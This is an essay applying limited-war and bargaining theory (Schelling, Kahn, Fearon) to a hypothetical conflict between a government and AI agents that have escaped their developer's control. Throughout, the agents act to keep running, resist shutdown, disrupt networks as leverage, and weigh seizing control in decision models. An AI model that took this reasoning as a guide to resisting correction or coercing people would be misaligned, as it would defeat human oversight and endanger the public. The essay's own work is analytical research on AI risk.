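# Limited War Theory and Tacit Restraint as Models for Contained Human-AI Conflict

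## What is limited war, and what would a limited conflict with AI look like?

A limited war is one in which at least one side deliberately uses less force, or seeks less, than it could. In a total war, each side tries to disable the other completely. The American political scientist Robert Osgood judged in his encyclopedia article *Limited War* that states had fought the great majority of their wars for ends far short of domination and by means far short of destroying the enemy's society. He found significant limits even in the two world wars.

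Limited war theorists, mostly Americans writing in the 1950s and 1960s, tried to explain why enemies who could do far worse to each other often stop short, frequently without a treaty or negotiation to set the limits. A newer question is whether humans and AI systems could show the same restraint. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, doubts it. He largely accepts the Cold War account of restraint, but worries that it depends on similarities between human enemies, and that without them a war between humans and AI systems may slide towards total war.

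### Limited in what?

Belligerents can hold back along at least five lines:

- Aims. A state may want a province or a concession and leave the enemy's government standing.
- Weapons. Neither side in Europe used poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, though both had it.
- Targets. Armies have often spared prisoners, hospitals and cities that declared themselves open.
- Territory. The fighting may stay inside one country while the homelands of the larger powers remain out of bounds.
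- Participants. Osgood counted more than fifty limited wars in the two decades after 1945, and in none of them did the United States and the Soviet Union both fight directly.

A war can be strictly limited in one of these respects and unlimited in another, and the fighting in a limited war can still be intense. In Korea, from 1950 to 1953, the density of fire was comparable to that of the world wars. A war can also be more limited for some participants than for others. Osgood thought the Korean War was limited for the Americans and the Chinese but close to total for the two Korean governments, each of which was fighting for its existence.

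Definitions in the literature mix these lines. Lawrence (2024), in *Definition of Limited War*, calls a 1986 dictionary entry by Trevor Dupuy and two colleagues the best available. It requires that at least one contestant regard its sovereignty and most vital interests as safe, and that the war be limited in at least one respect, such as area or resources. Stoker (2016), in *Everything You Think You Know About Limited War is Wrong*, objects to any definition that relies on means, because nobody can say how much effort falls short of the utmost, so the label gets applied to almost every war that is not enormous. Stoker would sort wars by political aim alone, as the British naval theorist Julian Corbett did. A war to overthrow the enemy government is unlimited, and a war for anything less is limited. By that test the Korean War changed category twice, because the Truman administration adopted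 an unlimited aim in September 1950 and dropped it in May 1951.

The dispute matters when one side is an AI system. If humans want to switch the system off for good, their aim is about as unlimited as an aim can be by Stoker's test, however gently they pursue it. By a test of means, the conflict could still be limited, since shutting the system down with a court order and a disconnected cable is very different from doing it with an air strike. Osgood noted that the parties to a civil war may likewise use limited means while the stake, control of the government, is total. So it makes sense to count either kind of limit, as the broad definition does. But Stoker's emphasis on aims makes clear, as the broad definition does not, that a side whose existence is at stake has less reason to hold back than a side in a border dispute.

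Restraint also has to be a choice. The strategist John Garnett, whom Stoker quotes and disagrees with, held that a conflict counts as limited only if it could become total. The American economist Thomas Schelling took a similar view in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted at length in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Schelling excluded wars that stay small because one side is tiny or does not care enough, and even wars that stay small for humanitarian reasons. He meant wars in which each side keeps deterring the other with force it has not used while the fighting continues. His definition is narrower than the broad one, which includes one-sided restraint for any motive.

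Wars are often limited by both a lack of means and deliberate restraint. Eighteenth-century European monarchies fought short wars of manoeuvre partly because they could not raise or pay for larger forces. But Osgood pointed out that their weapons differed little from those used in the far more destructive wars before and after, so he also attributed the limits to modest dynastic aims, a rough balance among about five major powers, and respect for the laws of war. Similarly, if an AI system does little harm only because it lacks the ability to do more, its behaviour is no evidence of what it would do with more power.

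### Where the theory came from

The usual starting point is Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in the 1830s. He described a war that escalates by its own logic to the utmost violence, and treated it as a theoretical ideal that real wars never reach. Real wars serve political purposes, which govern their scale and intensity. For the next hundred years, few people developed this into a theory of restraint. According to Osgood, those who hoped for peace after the First World War tried to prevent war altogether and generally ignored the problem of limiting it.

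Two developments changed that. In Korea, American and Chinese armies fought each other and the war stayed local, which Osgood says contradicted all previous Western expectations. George Marshall, then the American defence secretary, told the Senate in May 1951 that he would call it a limited war and hoped it would remain one. The other development was the hydrogen bomb, together with the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. President Eisenhower's administration wanted no more Koreas and planned to deter even local attacks by threatening nuclear retaliation, a policy called massive retaliation. Critics in the army, the navy and the universities found the threat less and less believable. If the Soviet Union could answer with its own nuclear weapons, an American president facing a small invasion would have to choose between giving way and catastrophe. The critics wanted an option between the two,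 so they had to explain how a limited war could stay limited.

The early texts on limited war that Freedman and Michaels (2019) cite in *Limited Objectives* range from Bernard Brodie's 1954 article "Unlimited Weapons and Limited War" to 1957 books by Henry Kissinger and Robert Osgood. Osgood's *Limited War* became the standard statement of the theory. He argued that political leaders must fix a definite objective and hold the fighting to it. Echevarria (2021), in *Bernard Brodie, Robert Osgood, and Limited War*, finds that Osgood and Brodie both started from the assumption that armed conflict escalates almost automatically to the greatest violence possible unless someone prevents it.

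Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, shifted the question from how a government disciplines itself to how two enemies find the same stopping place. He included that argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, where he wrote that the analysis suggested enemies can find limits without overt negotiation but gave "no new strong sense of probability" (Schelling, 1980). He considered the facts of Korea and of gas going unused more persuasive than his reasoning. Morton Halperin's *Limited War in the Nuclear Age* followed in 1963. Herman Kahn built *On Escalation* (1965) around the escalation ladder, an ordered list of steps from mild pressure to all-out war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling treated war itself as bargaining over both the outcome and the manner of fighting.

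In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed that even a nuclear war between the superpowers might be limited by sparing cities. Each side would keep sparing the other's remaining cities to protect its own. Schelling thought the proposal important because it extended the idea of restraint beyond small wars, though it has never been tested.

Brodie and Osgood supposed that war escalates by itself, so their remedy is discipline, which a government can impose on its own forces. Schelling's remedy requires landmarks that both enemies can see, and neither can impose these on the other. For this reason, most of the argument about AI depends on Schelling.

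### Four terms

Tacit bargaining means reaching a mutual understanding through actions and expectations, without a spoken or written agreement. One side refrains from bombing across a river, the other refrains from bombing a port, and after a while each counts on the other to keep holding back. Actions can't convey detailed terms, so whatever the two sides propose this way has to be simple.

A focal point is an option that stands out to both sides, so that each expects the other to settle on it. In Goldstein's example, two players win a prize if they silently pick the same number above zero, and people tend to pick 1. Schelling's military example is a retreating army that reaches a river. Both commanders can see that the army will make its stand there, and if it gives up the river there is no other obvious place to stop. The river works as a focal point because it is conspicuous, even if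 it is neither fair nor especially easy to defend.

A threshold is a step in a conflict that both sides see as different in kind from what came before. The first use of a nuclear weapon is the standard case, even if the weapon is less destructive than a large conventional raid. Schelling noticed that thresholds of the form "none at all" hold up better than thresholds of degree, because "no gas" is clear while "some gas" leaves room to argue about how much, where, and against whom.

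A red line is a limit that one side declares, threatening a response if the other crosses it. A threshold exists only if both sides see it. For example, a government could announce that an AI system may use at most ten thousand processors. Unless something sets that number apart, the system has little reason to believe that the government would fight over another hundred.

### Which AI systems the question concerns

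Most AI systems could not take part in a limited war in any interesting sense. Goldstein restricts his argument to systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have power on a human scale.

He gives several reasons to expect AI systems' goals to conflict with people's. Developers train their systems indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, so the reward may not match what they intended, or a goal that looks right in training may turn out differently in new settings. He adds that more resources and autonomy help with almost any goal, so even systems with innocent purposes may end up competing with people for both. These arguments don't prove that such systems will exist, so the question is whether, if attempts to give AI systems acceptable goals fail, the resulting conflict could stay contained.

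Restraint of the kind Schelling described requires strategic reasoning, the ability to anticipate what others will decide and plan accordingly, because an adversary that cannot foresee a reprisal cannot be deterred by one. Goldstein divides this ability into planning, modelling others' beliefs, awareness of one's own situation, and deception, and he cites evidence that language models already had a good share of these abilities by 2024.

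Relative power does the most to set the boundaries of limited conflict. AI systems much weaker than humans may have hostile goals and still pose little threat, since people can turn them off. Vastly stronger systems would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein compares them to a person stepping on an anthill. As the gap in power widens, the harm that conflict does to the stronger side shrinks towards zero, and so does its motive for a deal. That leaves a wide range in the middle. Goldstein describes this range in terms of abilities (systems that can do broadly what humans can do, including cyberattacks and attacks with drones or biological weapons), but for a theory of restraint the relevant measure is whether each side can inflict harm the other would rather avoid. A group of AI systems could meet that test while being much weaker than humanity as a whole.

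The upper boundary may also be less sharp than the anthill example suggests. Schelling wrote at length about Japan in the summer of 1945, which could no longer win and had vastly more to lose than the United States but still had things to bargain with. The Americans wanted a quick, orderly occupation and a government that could order Japan's scattered garrisons to surrender, and they could get these only with Japanese cooperation. By the same reasoning, a much stronger AI system might keep bargaining for as long as it needed something that people could withhold, such as the upkeep of power stations and chip factories. How long it would need such things is a separate question.

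Goldstein counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for a purpose as war, so the AI systems would not have to form a state. He thinks the AI side could be one very capable agent, a swarm of identical agents, or some kind of union or company. He expects a conflict inside existing countries to look more like a civil war than a war between nations.

### An imagined conflict

Suppose that, for whatever reason, a group of AI agents is operating outside its developer's control. The agents have some computing capacity and money, and they want to keep running, at least in the sense that they consistently act to do so. The developer and a government want to shut them down.

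Neither side can win without seriously harming its own interests. The government could stop the agents by cutting power to the data centres where their software runs, but this would also disrupt the banks, hospitals and shops that rely on the same data centres. The agents could damage networks and services that people depend on, but they depend on the same networks, and serious damage would bring governments around the world into the search for them.

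In a contained outcome, the government freezes part of the agents' money and closes one site. The agents interrupt the developer's commercial services for about as long as those measures last and leave everyone else alone. Nobody announces any rules, but over the following weeks both sides limit their actions to money and computing. Neither side attacks hospitals or power grids, and no other countries or AI systems get involved. Eventually the two sides settle. Perhaps the agents keep running with a fixed amount of capacity, under inspection, or perhaps they agree to stop and the developer stores them without deleting them. Schelling contrasted unconditional surrender with unconditional extermination. For an AI system that cares about being started again, storage might be the difference between the two, though nobody knows whether a system would care.

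In a total conflict, the government tries to shut down every machine the agents could run on, whatever else runs there. The agents try to disable everyone capable of doing so, which means attacking electricity, communications and eventually the institutions that direct the shutdown. Each side treats the other's survival as intolerable, and the conflict ends when one of them can no longer act. Very many people could die, most of whom would have had no part in the dispute.

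A contained conflict is not necessarily a good outcome. Stoker criticizes American limited wars on the grounds that governments that refuse to pursue victory may end up in a war without end. A government could reasonably prefer an expensive shutdown now to a settlement that leaves the AI agents in place. The case for containment is strongest if the alternative is total conflict, and weakest if the government can still win decisively without unacceptable losses.

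A settlement also requires someone to negotiate with. In 1847 General Winfield Scott halted his army outside Mexico City because an assault might have scattered the officials and left no one to negotiate. Goldstein argues that the internal structure of the AI side matters less than the game it is playing. That seems right for how a conflict starts, but less so for how it stops. If each agent decides for itself, a bargain with some of them does not bind the rest, and the government has little to gain by holding back. Unlike the total outcome, the contained outcome therefore depends on the agents being able to decide as a group and on a decision to stop holding.

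## Why would enemies hold back without an agreement?

War destroys things that both sides want. Two enemies who foresee a war can usually think of a settlement that would leave each of them better off than fighting, even if they loathe each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built what became the standard model of war on this observation and asked why states so often fail to find such a settlement. The model is also a good starting point for explaining restraint, because it shows how much enemies can gain by not fighting, or by not escalating.

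### The price of fighting

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they go to war, each has a 0.5 chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 20 percent of the prize, leaving 0.8 for the winner. Each side's expected return from war is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and each should accept any settlement that gives it more than that. Since B gets whatever A doesn't, any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better than war for both. That range is 0.2 wide, which equals the share of the prize that war would destroy.

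This holds for any odds. If A wins with probability p and war destroys a share d, the least A will accept is p(1 − d) and the most B will let A have is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The difference is d. With p at 0.3, for example, the range moves down to 0.24–0.44 and is still 0.2 wide. Goldstein uses the same figures but words this loosely, placing the possible bargains between p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d). Those are the shares each side expects for itself from war, so B's must be subtracted from 1 to get the most it will let A have. Without that step, both figures would be 0.4 at even odds and there would be no range.

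In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100 but can instead pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what is at stake, which matters a good deal for AI. If neither side cares much about the issue, even modest damage is large relative to the stakes, and the range of splits both prefer to fighting is wide. The range shrinks when one side is fighting for its existence, because that side may consider even heavy damage small by comparison.

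Fearon needs three assumptions: each side has some true probability of winning, neither side likes to gamble, and the prize is divisible. He considers none of them very demanding for states. I am less confident that the second holds for AI systems. A system that needed all of the computing capacity to reach its goal might see no value in half of it, and would then prefer an even chance of everything to a guaranteed half.

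Compromise may be possible even though the issue looks indivisible, since an AI system either keeps running or it doesn't. Fearon argues that in human disputes the parties can nearly always add money, link the issue to another one, take turns or draw lots. He cites Mafia bosses who shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid a war between families. In the imagined conflict between the AI agents and the government, capped capacity and storage are compromises of this sort, and permission to run for a fixed period would be another.

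The same reasoning applies after the fighting has started. If a limited war would destroy a fifth of the prize and a total war would destroy four fifths, keeping the war limited saves the two sides three fifths of it. Both therefore have a motive for restraint, but each still needs a reason to believe that if it holds back, the other will too.

### The power to hurt

"The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt, the ability to inflict pain that can be withheld in exchange for good behaviour. A government that disconnects a server is using brute force, which works regardless of the goals of the software running on it. A government that freezes a tenth of the agents' money to make them fear losing the rest is using the power to hurt. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt works best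 in reserve, because the prospect of further damage is what changes the victim's behaviour.

Restraint benefits each side only while both still have something valuable to lose. McNamara's proposal to spare cities in a nuclear war relied on this, since nobody can threaten a city they have already destroyed. If the government seizes nine of the agents' ten sites in the first hour, it can still bargain by threatening the tenth. If it seizes that one too, any agents surviving elsewhere have no further reason to spare the power grid. The agents face the same problem, because once they shut down every bank, the government gains nothing by leaving them alone.

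The victim also has to believe that giving way will end the pain. Schelling remarks that the prospect of certain death may stun a person but leaves him no choice. A government that announced it would delete every copy of the agents no matter what they did would give up its influence over what they did in the meantime. The two sides' interests can't be completely opposed, either. If each side's main goal were to make the other suffer, they would have nothing to trade.

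Two armies can cancel out each other's strength, but one side's pain does not reduce the other's. So a side that would certainly lose a contest of strength may still be able to hurt the winner badly. Schelling thought nuclear weapons had made this much more important. In earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's forces before it could do its worst to the enemy's population. With nuclear weapons, each side could do it at the start, so any restraint had to come during the war rather than after the victory. An attack on shared computer networks would be somewhat similar, since AI agents could interrupt hospitals and payments without first defeating anyone.

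Schelling says that coercion requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose, and he observes that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." For strategic purposes, having something to lose is enough. If AI agents reliably act to keep running, a threat to stop them can influence what they do, whether or not they feel anything. But the government has to threaten something the agents act to protect, and this may be hard to identify. Destroying one copy of a program achieves little if forty others are doing the same work. Schelling makes a similar point about the bombing of London in 1940. The raids might terrify individual Londoners, but to Churchill's government they mainly caused inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to coerce it.

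### Limited or total war as a game

Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game in which each side chooses without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If these are shares of the prize, a limited war destroys a fifth of it and a total war destroys four fifths. Both sides do best if both hold back. But a side that holds back while the other goes all out gets nothing, so the best reply to total war is total war. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for a rabbit if either doubts that the other will turn up.

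Let q be the probability that B holds back. Limited war then gives A an average payoff of 0.4q, and total war gives it 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. The two are equal when q is 0.5. A therefore has to think B at least as likely as not to hold back, but it doesn't have to trust B or believe that B means well. A focal point can restrain enemies without an agreement because, once each side expects the other to keep to a limit, keeping to it is the best reply. Whether humans and AI systems would see the same limits is far from obvious.

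The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. Suppose that total war does less damage to the AI side, and it gets 0.2 instead of 0.1 when both go all out. Perhaps its software can survive on scattered machines while its human opponents lose their hospitals. Total war now gives the AI 0.3q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.1q, and restraint is the better choice only if q is at least 2/3. The humans' payoffs have not changed, but their position is worse because the AI needs more reassurance before it will hold back.

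Raising the reward for betrayal does more damage to restraint. If a side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.5 instead of 0.3, total war becomes the better choice whether the opponent holds back (0.5 rather than 0.4) or goes all out (0.1 rather than 0). The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides go all out and get 0.1 each, although both would prefer the 0.4 they would get from mutual restraint. Shared expectations alone no longer secure restraint, because even a side certain that the other would hold back would do better by attacking. Something else has to change the payoffs, such as the prospect of many further dealings with the same opponent.

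Restraint fails even if only one side faces this temptation. If the AI alone could get 0.5 by betrayal, it would choose total war whatever the humans did. The humans would foresee this and choose total war as well, since getting 0.1 is better than getting nothing.

### Which game fits the imagined conflict?

Restraint without an agreement depends mostly on what each side would gain by going all out while the other held back. In the imagined conflict, each side relies on what it would be attacking, so even a successful surprise attack would badly hurt the attacker. This makes the conflict a stag hunt, in which restraint is possible but not certain.

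Restraint in this conflict depends on each side needing what the other could destroy, so small changes to the story would alter it. If all the agents ran in one isolated building, the government could end the conflict in an afternoon and would be strongly tempted to do so. Knowing that, the agents would have little reason to wait. If instead the agents could keep power stations and chip factories going without human help, they would be the ones tempted to end it.

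*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov 2026) gives a gloomier account. It models an AI that earns the same reward for every period it keeps running, discounts future rewards by 1 percent per period, and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown in each period. Never resisting is worth about 50 periods of reward to the AI. Seizing control, which removes the danger of shutdown, is worth 99 periods minus whatever the AI loses in the fight. So it fights unless it would lose more than about 49 periods of reward by fighting. Saklakov argues that if an AI loses nothing by fighting, no stable peace is possible.

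His model, however, assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, the system would need about a 51 percent chance of success to justify an attempt, even if fighting caused it no losses. By his figures, if the risk of shutdown fell to zero, carrying on as before would be worth 100 periods and fighting at most 99. A government that could credibly promise not to shut the agents down would remove most of their reason to attack, although it might have good reasons not to make that promise.

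Total war might also be so terrible that a side would rather absorb the other's attacks than answer them. The conflict would then resemble chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Causes of War*, a survey of formal models by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), explains that fear drives aggression in a stag hunt, so a show of toughness can start the war it was supposed to prevent. In chicken, a lack of fear drives aggression, and toughness may make the opponent back down. A government that didn't know which game it was in wouldn't know whether to threaten or to reassure. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's chicken models, making war more damaging also makes it more likely, because each side expects bigger concessions and takes more risks to get them.

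Even in a stag hunt, restraint can fail if each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. Suppose that 2 percent of possible opponents would attack no matter what. In Goldstein's game the other players would still hold back, because a 98 percent chance of restraint is far above the 50 percent that each side needs. But some opponents may be nervous enough to attack unless they are almost certain of being safe. They raise the risk of being attacked, which leads slightly calmer opponents to attack too, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström show that if there is an advantage in striking first, enough uncertainty about the opponent, and nobody who would hold back in all circumstances, every type ends up attacking, however rare the committed attackers are. They also show that when committed attackers are rare enough, some players who are more reluctant to attack will deliberately leave themselves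 unable to do so, which can keep the peace.

### Why the bargain may fail anyway

Fearon gives two main reasons why wars happen even if a better deal always exists. One is private information, together with a motive to lie about it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Powell (2006) traces commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power, which are a worry if one side is an AI system that keeps improving. Goldstein also counts the choice between limited and total war as a commitment problem, since neither side can guarantee its own restraint.

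Private information matters because the bargaining range depends on both sides roughly agreeing on the odds. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If war destroys 20 percent of the prize, then under the model Russia expects about 0.8 from war and Japan 0.4. Together they expect 1.2 from a prize of 1, so no settlement can satisfy both.

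Two sides can be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a deal remains possible until their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.25. If war would destroy four fifths, two sides that were each certain of winning would still expect only a fifth of the prize each, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. So mistakes about who would win are most dangerous when the sides also expect the war to destroy little.

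The Japanese knew from better intelligence and their own recent reforms that their army was stronger than it looked, but the Russians had no reason to believe them, because any state in Japan's position would have claimed the same. States also keep their war plans secret because an enemy who knows a plan can prepare for it. Baliga and Sjöström report that if both sides know the balance of power, dividing the prize in proportion to strength keeps the peace, even if neither knows how much the other dreads war. If strength is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Strong parties have to get more, which gives weak ones a reason to pose as strong, and only some risk of war can discourage them. For a government facing AI agents, then, not knowing what they can do is more dangerous than not knowing how much they mind fighting.

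Goldstein thinks this kind of failure is especially likely between humans and AI systems. There is no obvious way to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a conflict. The two sides have no earlier wars to learn from, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where there is little record of any kind. An AI side would also have unusual strengths and weaknesses. For example, biological weapons may not harm it. AI systems may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and their developers only partly understand how they reach decisions.

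None of this shows that the two sides would disagree, since, as Goldstein recognises, they could be equally unsure. He gives three reasons to expect disagreement: AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, humans may be too confident, and both sides may bluff. The overconfident humans he describes regard AI systems as docile tools and in effect put their own chance of winning at 1. If the AI side thinks the odds are even, the situation is the same as in the Russo-Japanese case.

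Goldstein claims to show that war could break out even if both sides played their best strategies, but of his reasons, only bluffing clearly meets that standard. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he classes disagreement about identical evidence as bounded rationality, meaning reasoning limited by the difficulty of the problem. Goldstein's other two reasons may still be more realistic, but they describe mistakes. Better testing and more careful leaders could reduce those mistakes but would not eliminate bluffing.

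Proving what they can do might be harder for AI agents than for most armies. If the agents could disrupt a payment network through a hidden flaw, they could prove it only by revealing the flaw, and the government would then repair it. The government would have a similar difficulty if it found the agents' secret servers, because the agents would move them once it proved it knew where they were. Each side therefore has a reason to hide the facts that the other would need to judge what a fair settlement looks like.

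Limited fighting can convey some of this information. Fearon notes that an action that involves sacrifice or risk can be convincing where a statement isn't, and he counts limited military engagements among the possible signals. The government would learn more from a twenty-minute interruption of the developer's services than from any message the agents sent. But such a signal persuades only if a weaker or less determined group would not have risked sending it, so the agents would have to run a real risk of starting the larger war.

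## How do escalation ladders and thresholds keep a war small?

Suppose the AI agents interrupt the developer's services for twenty minutes to show that they are serious. The government needs to see that this is a small step and know roughly what a large one would look like. Otherwise it may mistake the interruption for the start of an all-out attack. Cold War strategists worked on this problem in two ways. Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned nuclear strategist, tried to list the steps between a quarrel and a war of annihilation. Schelling asked why enemies stop at some steps and not at others.

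### Kahn's forty-four rungs

Kahn published an escalation ladder with 16 rungs in 1962 and expanded it to 44 three years later in *On Escalation*. At the bottom is an "ostensible crisis", in which governments use the language of crisis without quite meaning it. At the top is "spasm war", in which each side fires everything it has. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by thresholds. *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, on the fan-made Baloogan Campaign Wiki, describes every rung, and the table below condenses the list.

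| Rungs | Kahn's group | Examples | Threshold at the top of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Starting a crisis that could get out of hand |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Shows of force, mobilisation, harassing acts of violence | Nuclear war becomes believable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums, worldwide blockade | Open and deliberate use of nuclear weapons |
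| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war, evacuation of most city dwellers | Attack on a superpower's homeland |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A strike on an empty desert, then on a dam or a bridge | General war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on missiles and bases that try to spare cities | Deliberate attack on cities |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading city for city, spasm war | None |

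Kahn thought a crisis need not pass through the rungs in order or keep going up. In passages from his books collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he writes that many paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war and that nobody has to follow any of them. He also compared the ladder to a seven-floor department store whose lift can stop at any floor. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) also stresses that Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thinking, not a template.

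The order of the rungs was partly guesswork. Kahn put a provocative break in diplomatic relations at rung 10, but admitted that in some circumstances people would dismiss it as a foolish gesture. He put limited attacks on civilians at rung 29, but thought they would probably belong much higher in any crisis of the mid-1960s. A government can also escalate by retaliating in a different part of the world (rung 13), so that each act looks modest although the conflict as a whole has grown.

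Kahn argued that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by trying harder, provided the other did not do the same. Each side therefore holds back mostly because it fears the other's reaction, and only secondarily because of the drawbacks of the next step itself. An escalation ladder does not restrain anyone by itself, but it helps a government work out how the other side might react before it moves.

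### Escalation dominance

A side has escalation dominance if it would come out ahead at every higher rung its enemy might climb to. The enemy may be losing at the current rung, but it has nothing to gain by moving up. In a book published in 1984, after his death, Kahn described the goal as making Soviet leaders always prefer conciliation to continued conflict and escalation. He thought this required far larger American forces than were needed to destroy the Soviet Union in retaliation, because the United States had also promised to defend Western Europe.

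If neither side has escalation dominance, the losing side may do better one rung up. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that escalation is especially likely when a side is at a disadvantage at the current level or faces a threat to its existence. Both conditions could hold in the imagined conflict. The government has the advantage in courts and banks, the agents may have it in computer networks, and the government probably regains it once physical force is used. So if the government freezes nearly all the agents' money, they have a reason to move the fight to networks. If the government then starts losing there, it has a reason to cut the power. Each move would be sensible for the side making it, but together they would take the conflict from a court order to hospitals without power.

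Superior strength alone is also not enough. As with any use of the power to hurt, the government has to offer the AI something that makes stopping worthwhile, such as storing it instead of deleting it.

### Why some steps stand out

In "The Idiom of Military Action", a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes thresholds as finite steps in the enlargement of a war that are conspicuous, somewhat arbitrary, and based on precedent. Enemies mostly recognise existing thresholds rather than invent them.

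His example is a map with a pin for every bomb that has fallen. If all the pins are south of a river, anyone looking at the map can see the rule the bombers are following, but the enemy sees no rule if the pins are south of an irregular line that exists only on the attacker's own map. A pilot can also tell which side of a river he is on, so his commander can enforce the limit, and everyone notices a bomb on the far side.

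A threshold may mark a difference that has no military importance. An airfield just north of the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, differs very little from one just south of it. Schelling thought nuclear weapons were a separate category because people treat them as one. A threshold's arbitrariness can even help. If one side had proposed a line ten miles north of the Yalu, the other could have replied that eight miles would be fairer, whereas the river was already there and both sides only had to accept it.

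As in Korea, fighting can be very heavy within recognised limits. A threshold lets each side know where more fighting would become a different kind of fighting, but it gives neither much reason to stay far below it.

### Why "none" is easier to hold than "a little"

Once a side has done something, the enemy expects it to do the same again, so it gains little by holding back. Schelling argues that if China had sent two divisions into Korea, no one would have thought a third required a major new decision. The United States could hardly have tolerated two divisions and then bombed Manchuria over the third. The limit could therefore have been no Chinese troops at all, but not a cap of two divisions.

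Schelling finds the same pattern in ordinary bargaining. Someone who has demanded 60 percent and drops to 50 can dig in there by asking, "If not here, where?" If he drops to 49, he no longer has that argument, and the other side will assume that he will keep sliding.

A side can exploit a limit of degree by taking steps too small to be worth resisting, a method known as salami tactics. Suppose again that the government limits the agents to ten thousand processors. Enforcing the limit would do the government 10 units of harm through disruption, and every extra thousand processors the agents take does it 1 unit of harm. As long as the government can hope that each step will be the last, it has no reason to act. After twenty steps it has suffered 20 units of harm, though no single step was worth resisting. If both sides instead expect any breach to lead to all the others, the first step threatens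 20 units of harm, and it makes sense for the government to accept 10 to stop it. A threshold creates that expectation. A rule of "no processors outside the licensed sites" would therefore be easier to defend than any numerical limit, even if the licensed sites were large.

Kahn likewise thought the clearest line in war was the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them. He quoted Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, who called it a firebreak, a difference in kind that both combatants can recognise and agree on if they want to. Kahn expected the firebreak to survive one nuclear explosion, but he thought two or three would wear it down, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third than after the first. He advised governments to preserve whatever thresholds exist, since enemies can rarely rebuild a custom they have broken.

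### Risk as a weapon

Few people would believe a government that threatened to start a war in which it would be destroyed. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes a step that could get out of hand, such as sending ships into disputed waters, and lets the danger put pressure on both sides. The threat can work even if the enemy doesn't believe the government would ever choose catastrophe, as long as it believes catastrophe might happen.

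Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, illustrate how resolve affects risk-taking with a defender who can answer a challenge cautiously or boldly. Caution carries a 5 percent risk of war and otherwise wins 0.4 of the prize; boldness carries a 20 percent risk and otherwise wins 0.75. If war is worth −1 to the defender, boldness is worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 on average, and caution 0.33. If war is worth −2, boldness is worth 0.2 and caution 0.28. Neither type of defender would start a war on purpose, but the more resolved one, for whom war is less bad, takes the larger risk. Kenkel and Schram show that this holds in every contest of this kind, however the bargaining proceeds, and that the more resolved side also does better on average.

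They also show that the pattern can reverse when a step harms the side that takes it. In another of their examples, the less resolved defender takes the riskier step because the mild one would hurt it almost as much, while the more resolved defender has a mild option that does it little harm and uses that. AI agents could be in the less resolved defender's position. If they can reach a payment network only through a hidden flaw, and any use of the flaw will expose it, they lose about as much from a short interruption as from a long one. They might choose the long one because they have few options, and the government could easily mistake that for determination.

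Not all escalation involves a gamble of this sort. Writers on the subject usually distinguish these cases:

- Deliberate escalation. One side crosses a threshold knowingly, because it expects to gain or to avoid losing. The agents shut down a payment network to force the government to unfreeze their money.
- Inadvertent escalation. One side intends its action, but doesn't realise that the other will see it as crossing a threshold. The government closes what it considers a minor site, which happens to hold the agents' only backup.
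- Accidental escalation. Something happens that nobody chose. Software meant to interrupt the developer's services spreads to a hospital.

Some writers, such as Kenkel and Schram, use "inadvertent" for both mishaps and misjudgements, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats and offers can discourage a deliberate step, but they don't prevent misunderstandings. Clear thresholds make misunderstandings less likely. Accidents depend mostly on how well each side controls its own people and machines, though their consequences also depend heavily on whether the other side believes they were accidents.

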